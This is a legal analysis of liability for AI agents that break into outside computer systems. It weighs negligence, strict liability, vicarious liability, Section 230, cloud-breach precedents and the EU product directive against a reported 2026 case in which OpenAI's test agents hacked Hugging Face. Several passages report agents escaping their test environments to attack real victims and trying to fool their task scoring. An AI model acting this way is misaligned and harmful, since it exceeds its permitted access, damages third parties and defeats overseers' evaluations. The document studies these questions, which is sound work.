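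Ramakrishnan argues that a general duty to prevent financial loss would cover too much. Someone who taught a teenager to code, for example, could be sued if the teenager used those skills for fraud. Ramakrishnan considers an AI developer different because it made the agent and its tendencies. Ramakrishnan adds that leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind common ideas of right and wrong, as they did with privacy.

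*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is also a helpful precedent. An investment bank's employee defrauded outsiders, and New York's highest court let the victims pursue a claim that the bank had supervised him negligently, although a dissenting judge called the harm a textbook case of pure economic loss. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. OpenAI's earlier warnings about its agents would let Hugging Face make a similar argument.

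However, the precedent involved a human employee who committed fraud, and an AI agent cannot legally commit a tort. A judge might also object to borrowing from the CFAA in particular, because Congress limited that statute to intentional access and the new duty would make companies liable for carelessness that the statute does not cover. Ramakrishnan accepts that each extension needs its own justification and that some will be difficult.

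The argument is also weaker against an Operator that did not build the model, since that Operator did not create the agent's tendencies. Ramakrishnan suggests that other firms in the supply chain might owe similar but narrower duties. Such an Operator is more naturally compared to a negligent supervisor, because it chose the agent's task, gave the agent access to tools and could have watched what it did.

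### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

The new duty would not help a Victim that cannot prove what the Operator did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for such cases. If an AI model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the jury may infer that the developer was careless, even if the claimant offers no other evidence of a breach. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

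Negligence law already lets courts infer carelessness from the type of accident, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The classic example is a barrel that falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, since barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone was careless. Older versions of the rule require the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is hard to meet when several firms build and run an AI system. Under the newer Restatement, the test is whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs.

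Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could identify a malfunction by asking either whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional tort if a human had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or outsiders. A break-in at an unrelated company meets both tests. The task of OpenAI's agents was to attack practice systems, and nobody expects the test of a hacking tool to include real victims. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that hacking was no malfunction because its agents were supposed to hack.

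Some courts may already be willing to infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the fact that an autonomous vehicle ran a red light, without examining the vehicle's data. Break-ins by AI agents are less familiar, so a judge may be slower to accept that they usually result from carelessness.

The doctrine would matter most to victims with few resources. Hugging Face can already cite published warnings and an outside review, but the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into have much less evidence to cite. Even California, which subpoenaed OpenAI in September, says in its complaint that the company returned mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Claimants may also struggle to find experts willing to testify, because many specialists outside the AI companies once worked for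 them or depend on them for access to models.

One objection is that claimants who could win without evidence would stop looking for it, and the public would learn less about how laboratories behave. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants would still have reason to look, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. The doctrine's more important limit is that it deals only with breach, so a Victim whose entire loss is financial would still need the new duty.

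### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under any version of negligence, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. A paper from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, raises the case in which every firm took the relevant safeguards but the agent still caused harm in a way nobody expected. The Victim then bears the loss unless the law imposes strict liability.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that strict liability should apply to advanced AI. Courts hold blasting companies strictly liable because dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected no matter how careful the crew is. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks advanced AI poses the same kind of risk to digital infrastructure, since safeguards on such complex systems will always be imperfect. Strict liability would also mean that juries don't have to decide what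 reasonable care means in a fast-moving research field.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for combining strict liability for advanced AI with punitive damages. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms. A narrower proposal, which Ramakrishnan associates with Weil and others, would apply strict liability only to harm from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. A firm would not be strictly liable for harm from its model's ability to send email efficiently, but it might be for harm from the model's ability to design a new pathogen.

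Ramakrishnan opposes even the narrower version, partly because it would be hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Ramakrishnan's broader objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit AI gives society, so if they must pay for all the harm, they may withhold useful abilities. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because developers would still avoid the specific abilities that might lead to lawsuits.

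These objections apply more strongly to strict liability for a public release than for a test like OpenAI's. A company that releases a model cannot foresee everything users will do with it, and many of those uses will be valuable. For its test, OpenAI chose the task and removed the filters itself. Such tests do benefit the public by showing how dangerous a model is before its release. But a strict liability rule limited to them would not discourage a company from offering medical advice or coding help.

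Existing doctrine is a greater problem for the Victim. Under the newer Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to firms that merely sell dangerous things, which helps Developers more than Operators. But as capable agents spread, running one will look increasingly like common use, which helps Operators. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss and stolen data, so the Victim would face much the same difficulty as in negligence. Calo predicted to Axios that courts will not impose strict liability on AI they consider socially useful, and for these reasons his prediction is a reasonable guide to current law. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures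 could change that law.

Porcaro would also extend strict liability beyond the Operator. A hosting provider and the model's user might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using a model, so the Victim could collect the whole award from either. Porcaro's example is a scam that depends on a model running in the cloud, which suggests a provider whose machines run the model. That description would not fit Modal in the July attack, because the agents only passed through a customer's server. Porcaro does not say whether a Host in Modal's position would also be liable.

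### Treating the agent as an employee, or as the company itself

OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, as Weil wrote in an article that eNCA quotes. Lior and other scholars would extend that rule to AI systems, making firms vicariously liable when their systems do something that would be a tort if a person did it.

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would fill some of the gaps in negligence law. He also sees little conceptual difficulty in saying that an AI agent intended to break in, since it was pursuing an end, whether or not it is conscious. His objections are mostly about other situations. For example, an agent sent to buy party supplies that defrauds a stranger on an unrelated matter would probably be acting outside the scope of its job. It is also hard to say when software has been "negligent", because there is often no sensible human standard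 for comparison. Vicarious liability would also miss firms that the agent was not working for, such as a careless testing contractor.

In the Hugging Face case, the argument over scope of employment could go either way. The Restatement of Agency excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. OpenAI could argue that the agents defeated the purpose of the test by trying to fool the scoring. Hugging Face could answer that the agents were still trying to score well on the task OpenAI had given them, much like an employee who cheats to meet a sales target. Hugging Face's argument seems better, but a court would reach it only if it first decided to treat software as an employee, which current agency law does not do.

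*Acting with AI* (2026) would choose the liability rule based on how people and the system interacted. Where a user and an agent plan together, it draws on independent contractor law, under which the hirer's control over the work matters. It treats "autonomous drift" separately. The July attack seems closer to drift, since nobody at OpenAI planned it with the agents.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes going further than vicarious liability. Anyone who deploys an AI system would be liable as if they had done everything the system did. Where a law requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. This would remove the main obstacle to a CFAA claim, and the transcripts of the agents' reasoning would become evidence of the company's legal intent.

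The post would hold fewer firms responsible than Porcaro would. If Anthropic runs its Claude model on Google's hardware, for example, only Anthropic would be responsible for what Claude does. The post argues that liability works best when it falls entirely on the party most able to prevent the harm.

Most objections in the comments concern the post's plan to include criminal liability. One commenter pointed out that a farmer whose animals wander onto a neighbour's land pays for the damage but isn't treated as a deliberate trespasser. Another said that prosecutors would rarely charge a company over a single employee's misconduct, so the comparison with employees does not support charging it over an agent's. A third noted that the law does not impose strict liability for machines that malfunction. The author replied to this last point that no tractor breaks into a neighbour's shed to steal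 seeds when asked to plant some.

The objections about punishment are much weaker if the rule covers only compensation. A civil version would resemble the existing rule for employers, except that a company, however careful, would also pay for an agent's crimes that were unrelated to its task. This version would almost certainly need legislation, because a judge cannot easily disregard a federal statute's requirement of human intent.

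### Which claims would reach a jury

The Victim can plead several of these theories in one complaint and would be sensible to do so. Under current law, ordinary negligence is the most likely to reach a jury, if the agent altered or disabled something the Victim owned and there is evidence like OpenAI's warnings. The California statute could let the Victim recover much more of the loss, but only if the Victim can prove knowledge. The table applies each theory to the Operator in the invented case and assumes that California law governs the state-law claims. Its amounts are rough estimates based on the breakdown of the $10 million above.

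| Claim against the Operator | What it depends on | Loss at stake | Would it reach a jury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal computer-misuse law | A person at the Operator intended the access | About $8 million | Probably not |
| California computer-misuse law | The Operator knew enough about the access | $8 million or more | Possibly, with specific warnings |
| Ordinary negligence | Lack of care, and damage to the Victim's own systems | About $3 million | Probably, with evidence of both |
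| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's duty | A court accepts the new duty | $8 million or more | Yes, if the court accepts it and there is evidence of carelessness or a malfunction doctrine |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | A court or legislature classifies the activity as abnormally dangerous | About $3 million, unless the rule also covers financial loss | Unlikely without new legislation |
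| Vicarious liability | A court treats software as an employee | About $3 million for trespass to the Victim's computers | Unlikely under current law |
| The agent's acts and intent count as the Operator's | New legislation | About $8 million | Yes, if enacted |

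## Finding a claim against the firms the agent passed through

A Victim with a strong claim against a rich Operator has little reason to sue anyone else. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit's September complaint names only OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, so it leaves out the firms whose systems the agents used on the way. Other Victims may not have that choice, because the Operator could be bankrupt, anonymous or beyond the reach of American courts. The Victim then has to find a careless Intermediary. The claim will nearly always be for negligence, since an Intermediary rarely knows enough about an attack to violate a computer-misuse statute.

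### When a firm must guard against someone else's conduct

The general duty of care covers risks that a firm's own conduct creates. It does not ordinarily require a firm to stop someone else from doing harm, even when it easily could. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty, partly because it feared limitless liability to anyone a gun might injure.

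One exception applies to a defendant that created the opportunity for the harm. The usual example is a driver who leaves the keys in a car that a thief then steals and crashes into someone. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's supreme court held that the car's owner owed the injured person no duty of care. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, it found a duty where workers had left a heavy truck overnight, with its keys, in a rough part of town. The truck was more dangerous than a car and more likely to be stolen.

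A special relationship can also create a duty, either with the person at risk, as a hotel has with its guests, or with the wrongdoer, as an employer has with its staff. It is less certain that actual knowledge creates one. In most states, a person who sees a stranger in danger has no duty to help. But a firm looks less like a bystander if it knows someone is misusing equipment it controls and leaves the equipment running.

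Courts developed these rules mainly for human criminals but would probably apply them to an AI agent too, treating the Operator as the outsider whose conduct the Intermediary failed to guard against.

### The Tenant and the account holder

In the invented case, the Tenant is the easiest firm on the route to sue. It decided what to put online and who could use it, and a login would have cost almost nothing. A server that runs strangers' code, like the one in the July attack, gives them a machine to attack from, whereas an open database mainly endangers the data inside it. The server is therefore more like the truck than the car. Attackers also scan the internet constantly for such servers, so the Tenant could hardly claim to be surprised that one was found.

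The Victim's best claim may depend on why the server was open. If the Tenant forgot to require a login, the stolen-vehicle cases are the natural comparison. If it meant to offer the public free computing, the Victim could allege negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand something dangerous to a person they should know is likely to misuse it. The Tenant's best answer to either claim is *Hamilton*, since an attacker could use the server against any company in the world. The July facts would make a good test case because the data-breach rulings mostly involve a different kind of claimant.

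An account holder whose password leaked has a better defence. The service controls everything about the account except the password and login settings, and an ordinary account is not obviously dangerous. Much depends on what the holder knew. A company that left a password in place for months after a warning that it was public is in a far worse position than one whose password a thief posted yesterday. Even a holder found liable may be a small business that cannot pay the judgment.

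### The test contractor and the software vendor

A contractor that builds a test environment controls the barrier between the agent and everyone else, and it knows that the agent's task is to break into systems. Its contract is with the laboratory, but outsiders can sometimes sue it too. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a firm that takes on a service it should recognise as necessary to protect third parties can be liable to them if its carelessness increases the risk of harm. New York similarly allows claims against a contractor that carelessly launches "a force or instrument of harm". An unintended route to the internet, such as the one in Irregular's tests for Anthropic and Meta, fits that phrase quite well.

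The contractor could respond that the laboratory released the agent and should have checked the connection itself. That is a good reason for the laboratory to pay a share, but it does not show that the contractor owed nothing. The bigger obstacle is that section 324A covers only physical harm, so the Victim must again show damage to its own systems. In one suit of this kind, guests of the hotel company Marriott also sued its contractor Accenture for negligence after hackers stole data from Marriott, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland.

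The software vendor controls its code and updates, but not what its customers rely on the software to do. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) describes a ruling that helps victims. Accellion sold an application for sending files securely, and consumers alleged that flaws in it had exposed their personal information. In October 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their negligence claim because they had plausibly alleged that the company owed them a duty.

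Accellion's product was supposed to keep those consumers' information safe. But a vendor such as JFrog may not know that a customer is relying on its software to contain a hacking agent, and no court has said that such a vendor must protect the people the agent reaches. The Victim would also have to prove carelessness, and a flaw that nobody had found is weak evidence of carelessness. A vendor that knew about the flaw and postponed the repair would face a much greater risk of liability. The Victim may also have a product liability claim, which has its own requirements.

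### Amazon and the Capital One breach

A Host owns the machines and can suspend a Tenant. It may notice unusual traffic, but it usually does not know what a Tenant's software is doing until someone complains. The closest rulings on its duties come from data breach cases.

In 2019 a hacker took personal information about 98 million Americans, approximately, that Capital One, a bank, had stored on Amazon's cloud. Amazon blamed the bank's configuration, not its own platform, according to AWSInsider's *Capital One Data Hack Leads to AWS Lawsuit* (2019). Modal said essentially the same thing seven years later. More than 60 lawsuits followed the Capital One breach. The combined complaint accused both companies of negligence, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and violations of state consumer-protection and breach-notification laws, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion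 for Preliminary Approval* (2022).

Amazon and Capital One asked the court to dismiss every claim, arguing in part that Virginia law recognises no duty in tort to safeguard personal information. In September 2020 the judge mostly refused, allowing negligence, unjust enrichment and contract claims to proceed in part or in full against both companies (Mealey's, 2020). Amazon then joined Capital One in asking the judge to reconsider. *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (Bloomberg Law, 2020) explains the bank's argument that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury. The judge stood by the ruling but later referred the question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to answer it.

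In 2021 Amazon asked for judgment without a trial, again arguing that it owed the consumers no duty. The consumers said Amazon should have secured its networks and known about the threats to the bank's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). The judge never ruled on the request, because Capital One agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also released Amazon. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) lists the dispute over duty among the risks of continuing the case. A claimant can therefore cite the litigation to show that a claim against a Host may survive dismissal, but not that Amazon owed anyone a duty.

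### Snowflake and its clients

The Snowflake litigation is larger and still ongoing. From about April to June 2024, criminals took data that companies kept on Snowflake's cloud platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs claim that more than 500 million people were affected. They sued Snowflake and clients such as Ticketmaster and AT&T, alleging that Snowflake and its clients were jointly responsible for security.

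The consumers say that multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, would have prevented the thefts. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that they blame the clients for not using it. The clients are thus in a similar position to the account holders in the July attack, and Snowflake is in a similar position to the Host.

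In October 2025 Judge Brian Morris let most of the case continue. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reported that Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree still faced negligence and other claims. Claims under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts also survived. So did most of the financial institutions' claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Banks usually sue after a breach to recover what they spent replacing cards and refunding fraud, so their claims may be a better guide for a hacked company than consumers' claims are.

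Two clients, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, have settled with the people who sued them. On 19 December 2025 the court permanently dismissed the same people's claims against Snowflake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) shows that Snowflake and the claimants jointly requested the dismissal, so the court did not rule on Snowflake's duties. The parties to the other claims were still gathering evidence in July 2026, when, Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports, the judge fined Ticketmaster $5,000 for "discovery abuses".

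### Cloudflare and a claimant it had never dealt with

A May 2025 ruling is closer to the Victim's situation. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius kept assets on BadgerDAO, a platform that used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Celsius alleged that Cloudflare issued API keys (codes that give software access to a system) before verifying the accounts behind them. A hacker obtained one, stayed hidden for two months and began taking funds, and Celsius lost more than $50 million. Cloudflare argued that it owed Celsius no duty because the two had no contract or other dealings.

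Bankruptcy judge Martin Glenn, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Cloudflare Motion to Dismiss*, let claims for negligence and gross negligence proceed. Glenn relied on New York rulings that find a duty where the defendant's relationship with the claimant or the wrongdoer enables it to reduce the risk. Cloudflare had allegedly taken on securing access to BadgerDAO, and it was in a unique position to protect a limited group. Glenn accepted Celsius's purely financial loss as sufficient without discussing the rule against recovering pure economic loss. A later court could be stricter, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true.

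It helped most of these claimants that the provider's service was supposed to protect something of theirs, which also limited how many people could sue. Capital One's settlement covered only people whose information the hacker had taken. The consumers in the Snowflake case had their data on Snowflake's platform, and Celsius kept its assets with Cloudflare's customer. A stranger attacked from a Host's machines lacks this connection. In the invented case, nobody hired the Host to protect the Victim, and the agent could have attacked any company online.

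A judge would therefore probably dismiss the Victim's claim against a Host that knew nothing about the attack. The Victim would have a better chance if someone had reported the open server and the Host had left it running, because the Host would then have known about the problem and been able to act.

### Whether Hosts should act as gatekeepers

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), by the law professors Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, argues that internet providers should bear more responsibility for malicious code such as viruses. People who write viruses are often impossible to find or too poor to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly deters them. Internet providers can spot infected machines, disconnect them and help identify the culprit. Victims cannot negotiate with every provider in advance, so without liability a provider has little reason to spend money protecting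 them.

Cloud companies have similar advantages. After the Capital One breach, Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, argued that Amazon could have built in protection against that type of attack. According to Threatpost, he suggested that Amazon require a special header on certain internal requests, which would make it harder to trick a customer's server into revealing its credentials. Amazon introduced a similar, optional safeguard in November 2019. One such change can protect thousands of Tenants, including those that never read security advice.

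How far the argument extends to AI agents depends on who runs them. If OpenAI runs the agent, a Victim can find the company and collect from it, so there is less need for a substitute defendant. If a criminal runs a downloaded model from an unknown address, the Host may be the only firm on the route that a court can reach.

Critics of gatekeeper liability reply that Hosts would block too much. In the invented case the Tenant pays the Host $50,000 a year. If the Host had to cover a $10 million loss whenever a Tenant's server contributed to one, it would lose money on any such customer with more than a 1-in-200 chance of causing that loss in a given year. It would have good reason to drop security researchers, new companies and anyone else whose traffic looked odd, even though their work benefits other people. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a careful Host pays nothing, but the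 problem remains as long as Hosts are unsure what a court will consider careful.

A Host also cannot easily tell whether a customer opened a service to the public by mistake or on purpose. To find out, it might have to inspect code and traffic that the customer expects it to keep private. These are good reasons not to make Hosts watch everything their customers do. They are much weaker reasons not to require safe default settings or a prompt response to a specific report, because neither requires the Host to guess which customers are dangerous.

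### Section 230

A Host might also claim protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else. A cloud company probably counts as such a provider, since the definition includes services that give many users access to a server. Whether the statute protects the Host depends on what the Victim accuses it of.

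The Host's best precedent is *Green v. America Online* (2003). A user alleged that another user had sent him a program that disrupted his computer, and that America Online had carelessly failed to police its service. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim and that a malicious program counted as information. A Host accused of failing to filter an agent's attack traffic would argue that the traffic is also information and that Section 230 bars the claim. A report from the Victim might not change the result, because another appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a provider keeps its protection even after a complaint.

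Other claims concern the Host's own conduct. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that a website's owner knew two men were using the site to find victims and warned nobody. The court let the claim continue because the owner could have warned people without removing anything its users had posted. By the same reasoning, Section 230 probably does not protect a Host from a claim that it supplied unsafe default settings or failed to warn a company it knew was under attack. The Victim still has to establish that the Host owed a duty.

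The statute also protects providers that block objectionable material in good faith, although courts disagree about how far that protection extends. If new legislation kept the protection but made Hosts liable for blocking too little, Hosts would have even more reason to block too much.

European law gives more weight to knowledge. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host can generally be liable for information its customers store only if it knows of illegal activity, or of facts that make the activity obvious, and fails to act quickly. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything. An attack relayed through a customer's server may not involve stored information, however.

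### Liability only for gross negligence

One compromise is to hold intermediaries liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. They would not have to pay for ordinary mistakes, so they would have less reason to turn customers away.

The burglar-alarm rulings that Glenn reviews suggest where the line would fall. New York's courts found no gross negligence where an alarm company had failed to wire a skylight that burglars then used to break in. They reached the opposite result where a company had allegedly known for weeks, if not months, that its equipment was malfunctioning and neither investigated nor told the customer. Cloudflare's defence is that it fixed the flaw within two days of a discussion on a public forum, while Celsius alleges that Cloudflare had ignored repeated warnings.

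On that standard, a Host that ignored reports about an open server for a month could be liable, and so could a contractor that knew its test network reached the internet but let the next test go ahead. A firm that never checked for problems would usually avoid liability, which might discourage Hosts from monitoring. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that Developers may avoid investigating their models' risks for fear of liability.

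The compromise handles the Tenant's case worst. Forgetting to require a login seems closer to leaving a skylight unwired than to ignoring an alarm for weeks, so the Tenant would probably pay nothing, even though its precaution was among the cheapest available. A legislature could fix this by keeping the ordinary negligence standard for firms that put an open server online and requiring gross negligence only for firms that host or supply the server.

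## Testing whether product liability applies

Product liability depends on who sold a product, so the agent's route across the internet matters less than it does in negligence. In the invented case, the natural defendants are the Developer, if it sold the agent to the Operator, and any firm that resold it. The Host and the Tenant supplied no part of the agent, so they could be liable only for defects in their own products. This claim is attractive to the Victim because it concerns the product's safety, so the Victim may not have to find out what the Developer's staff did wrong.

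Whatever the chain of firms, a court must ask whether the AI system is a product, whether anyone supplied it to someone else, and whether the law covers the claimant's kind of loss. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The July 2026 attack also raises the question of supply, because OpenAI used the model involved only internally. The EU's new directive classifies software as a product, but companies cannot claim under it.

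### Whether software is a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model, a federal trial court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product. A mother had sued the chatbot's maker after her teenage son's suicide. The court was considering a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. As a trial court decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

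Rulings on ordinary apps and platforms conflict. Ramakrishnan cites *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), in which a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In late 2023, a state court and a federal court in California disagreed about social media. The state court rejected the product liability claims because it considered a product to be static, whereas each user experiences a platform differently, but it let negligence claims continue. The federal court assessed each platform feature separately and found some, such as endless feeds, similar enough to physical goods to count as products.

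In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, considers this comparison with physical goods a poor test. Sharkey would instead ask whether the software is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. Under that test, ChatGPT would be a product, while an agent trained on one law firm's documents might be a service. A Victim's claim could therefore depend on how far someone had customised the agent, which the Victim is unlikely to know before suing.

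Courts also distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by people who fell ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's advice is somewhat like the contents of that book, but this distinction is less helpful to the Developer of an agent that logs in to a server and deletes files, because the agent is taking an action rather than providing information.

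The Victim should not need to have dealt with the Developer for product liability to apply. California extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by a pedestrian who said the app had distracted a driver. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

### What makes a design defective

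A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, such as a hairline crack in a bottle, or because it lacked a necessary warning. An agent that breaks into a server may be working as its maker built it, so the Victim will usually have to argue that the design itself is defective.

Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works poorly for third parties. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb, and a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the court should have used the expectations of the people who were injured.

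Most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its risks. California's version helps claimants because, once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at an acceptable cost. In the invented case, the safer design might be an agent that asks permission before it connects to a computer not mentioned in its task. The Developer would have to show that the convenience of an agent that never asks is worth the risk of break-ins.

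Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for much of what goes wrong. Developers run an automated search for settings that work instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, so the model can have tendencies nobody intended. The Victim's real complaint may be that the Developer tested the model too little, or that its staff failed to watch how customers used it, and neither failure is a feature of the product.

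The Victim can also plead negligence, but in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find the manufacturer negligent in designing it. A Victim whose main evidence is poor testing or monitoring should therefore keep that allegation separate from any claim about the design.

### Models that nobody has sold

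American product liability covers only products that a business has sold or otherwise distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that a model a company runs internally has been neither sold nor distributed. The main model in the July attack was an internal model, so Hugging Face would probably have no product liability claim against OpenAI even if every American court treated AI as a product.

The gap extends beyond a company's own tests. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer stores a model carelessly and an employee steals it. In another, the developer gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and a criminal on the tester's staff misuses it. The developer has not distributed the model commercially in either case. The UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model may fall into the same gap, if Anthropic provided the model for safety research rather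 than as an ordinary sale. A developer that publishes a model for free is probably outside product liability too, unless it did so for a commercial reason.

Courts could extend product liability, as some did when they applied it to firms that lease goods. Ramakrishnan replies that those firms were still supplying goods commercially. Extending it further could also make the wrong people liable, because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution. For example, a hobbyist who built a free model into a public app might be liable for harm caused by the model's defects.

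JFrog supplied its software to others, so Hugging Face could argue that the flaw made the software defective. JFrog could answer, much as it would to a negligence claim, that it did not supply the software as a barrier against hacking agents.

### Whether courts should extend product liability to AI

Sharkey argues that product liability has always expanded to cover new technology. When cars arrived, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with. When factories began to mass-produce consumer goods, courts held even careful manufacturers liable for defects. AI fits this history because the same code runs in many places, so one flaw can harm many people.

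Sharkey also expects lawsuits to bring out information about risks. Drug companies know more about their products than the regulator does, and patients' claims have uncovered dangers that the regulator missed. An AI company that could be sued over harm after release would have a similar reason to keep testing. Ramakrishnan fears that liability would instead discourage testing, because whatever a company learns about a risk can become evidence against it. Makers of other dangerous products investigate risks anyway, partly because regulators require it, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development. Sharkey's recommendation narrows the disagreement, because it combines product liability with safety review before release. Without such a review, Ramakrishnan's worry seems stronger.

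Sharkey's argument about supply chains would help a Victim when the Operator has no money. A company that makes a defective component can be liable for the harm it causes in someone else's product, so a Developer could not escape liability just because another firm built the agent around its model. Sharkey would go further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others later added to their equipment. That ruling applied maritime law to equipment that needed such parts, so it offers limited support for holding a Developer responsible for whatever tools an Operator connects.

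Ramakrishnan's most relevant objection for an agent's victims is that product liability still centres on consumers. Customers may prefer an agent that works quickly and rarely asks permission, while strangers would prefer that it stay off their servers, and negligence law protects both groups equally. He is nevertheless open to a strict rule limited to seriously alarming behaviour, and he models his proposed malfunction doctrine for negligence on one that already exists in product liability.

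Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, is more optimistic. He told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. That is plausible for chatbots sold to the public, but claimants in the United States who are harmed by internal tests will still have to rely on negligence law or a new statute.

### The EU's directive on defective products

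The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from defects even if the manufacturer was careful. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

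The directive can also cover some models that companies use only internally. Someone who makes a product for their own use can count as its manufacturer, and liability can begin when a company first uses the product in the EU in the course of business, even if it never sells it. An agent that a European bank builds and runs for itself could therefore be covered. A safety test on American servers probably would not be, because the first use must be in the EU. A company testing inside the EU could still argue that research is not yet commercial activity.

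Several firms may be liable for one agent. If one company builds an agent around another's defective model, both can be liable, the first as manufacturer of the product and the second as manufacturer of the component. The model's Developer has a defence if it proves that the agent's design, or the agent maker's instructions, caused the defect. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its EU importer or authorised representative is also liable. An Operator that only bought and ran the agent does not face product liability unless it substantially modified the agent before using it.

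A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This wording avoids much of the difficulty that American consumer-expectations tests create for injured people who did not buy or use the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

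Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective, including software that an agent exploits on its way to harming a third party. A vendor cannot avoid liability on the ground that a weakness appeared after the sale if it could have supplied the necessary security update but did not. It may still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to prove about a flaw that an AI agent found by itself. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

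### Proving the claim

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier for someone without access to the manufacturer's records. Once the claimant shows the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

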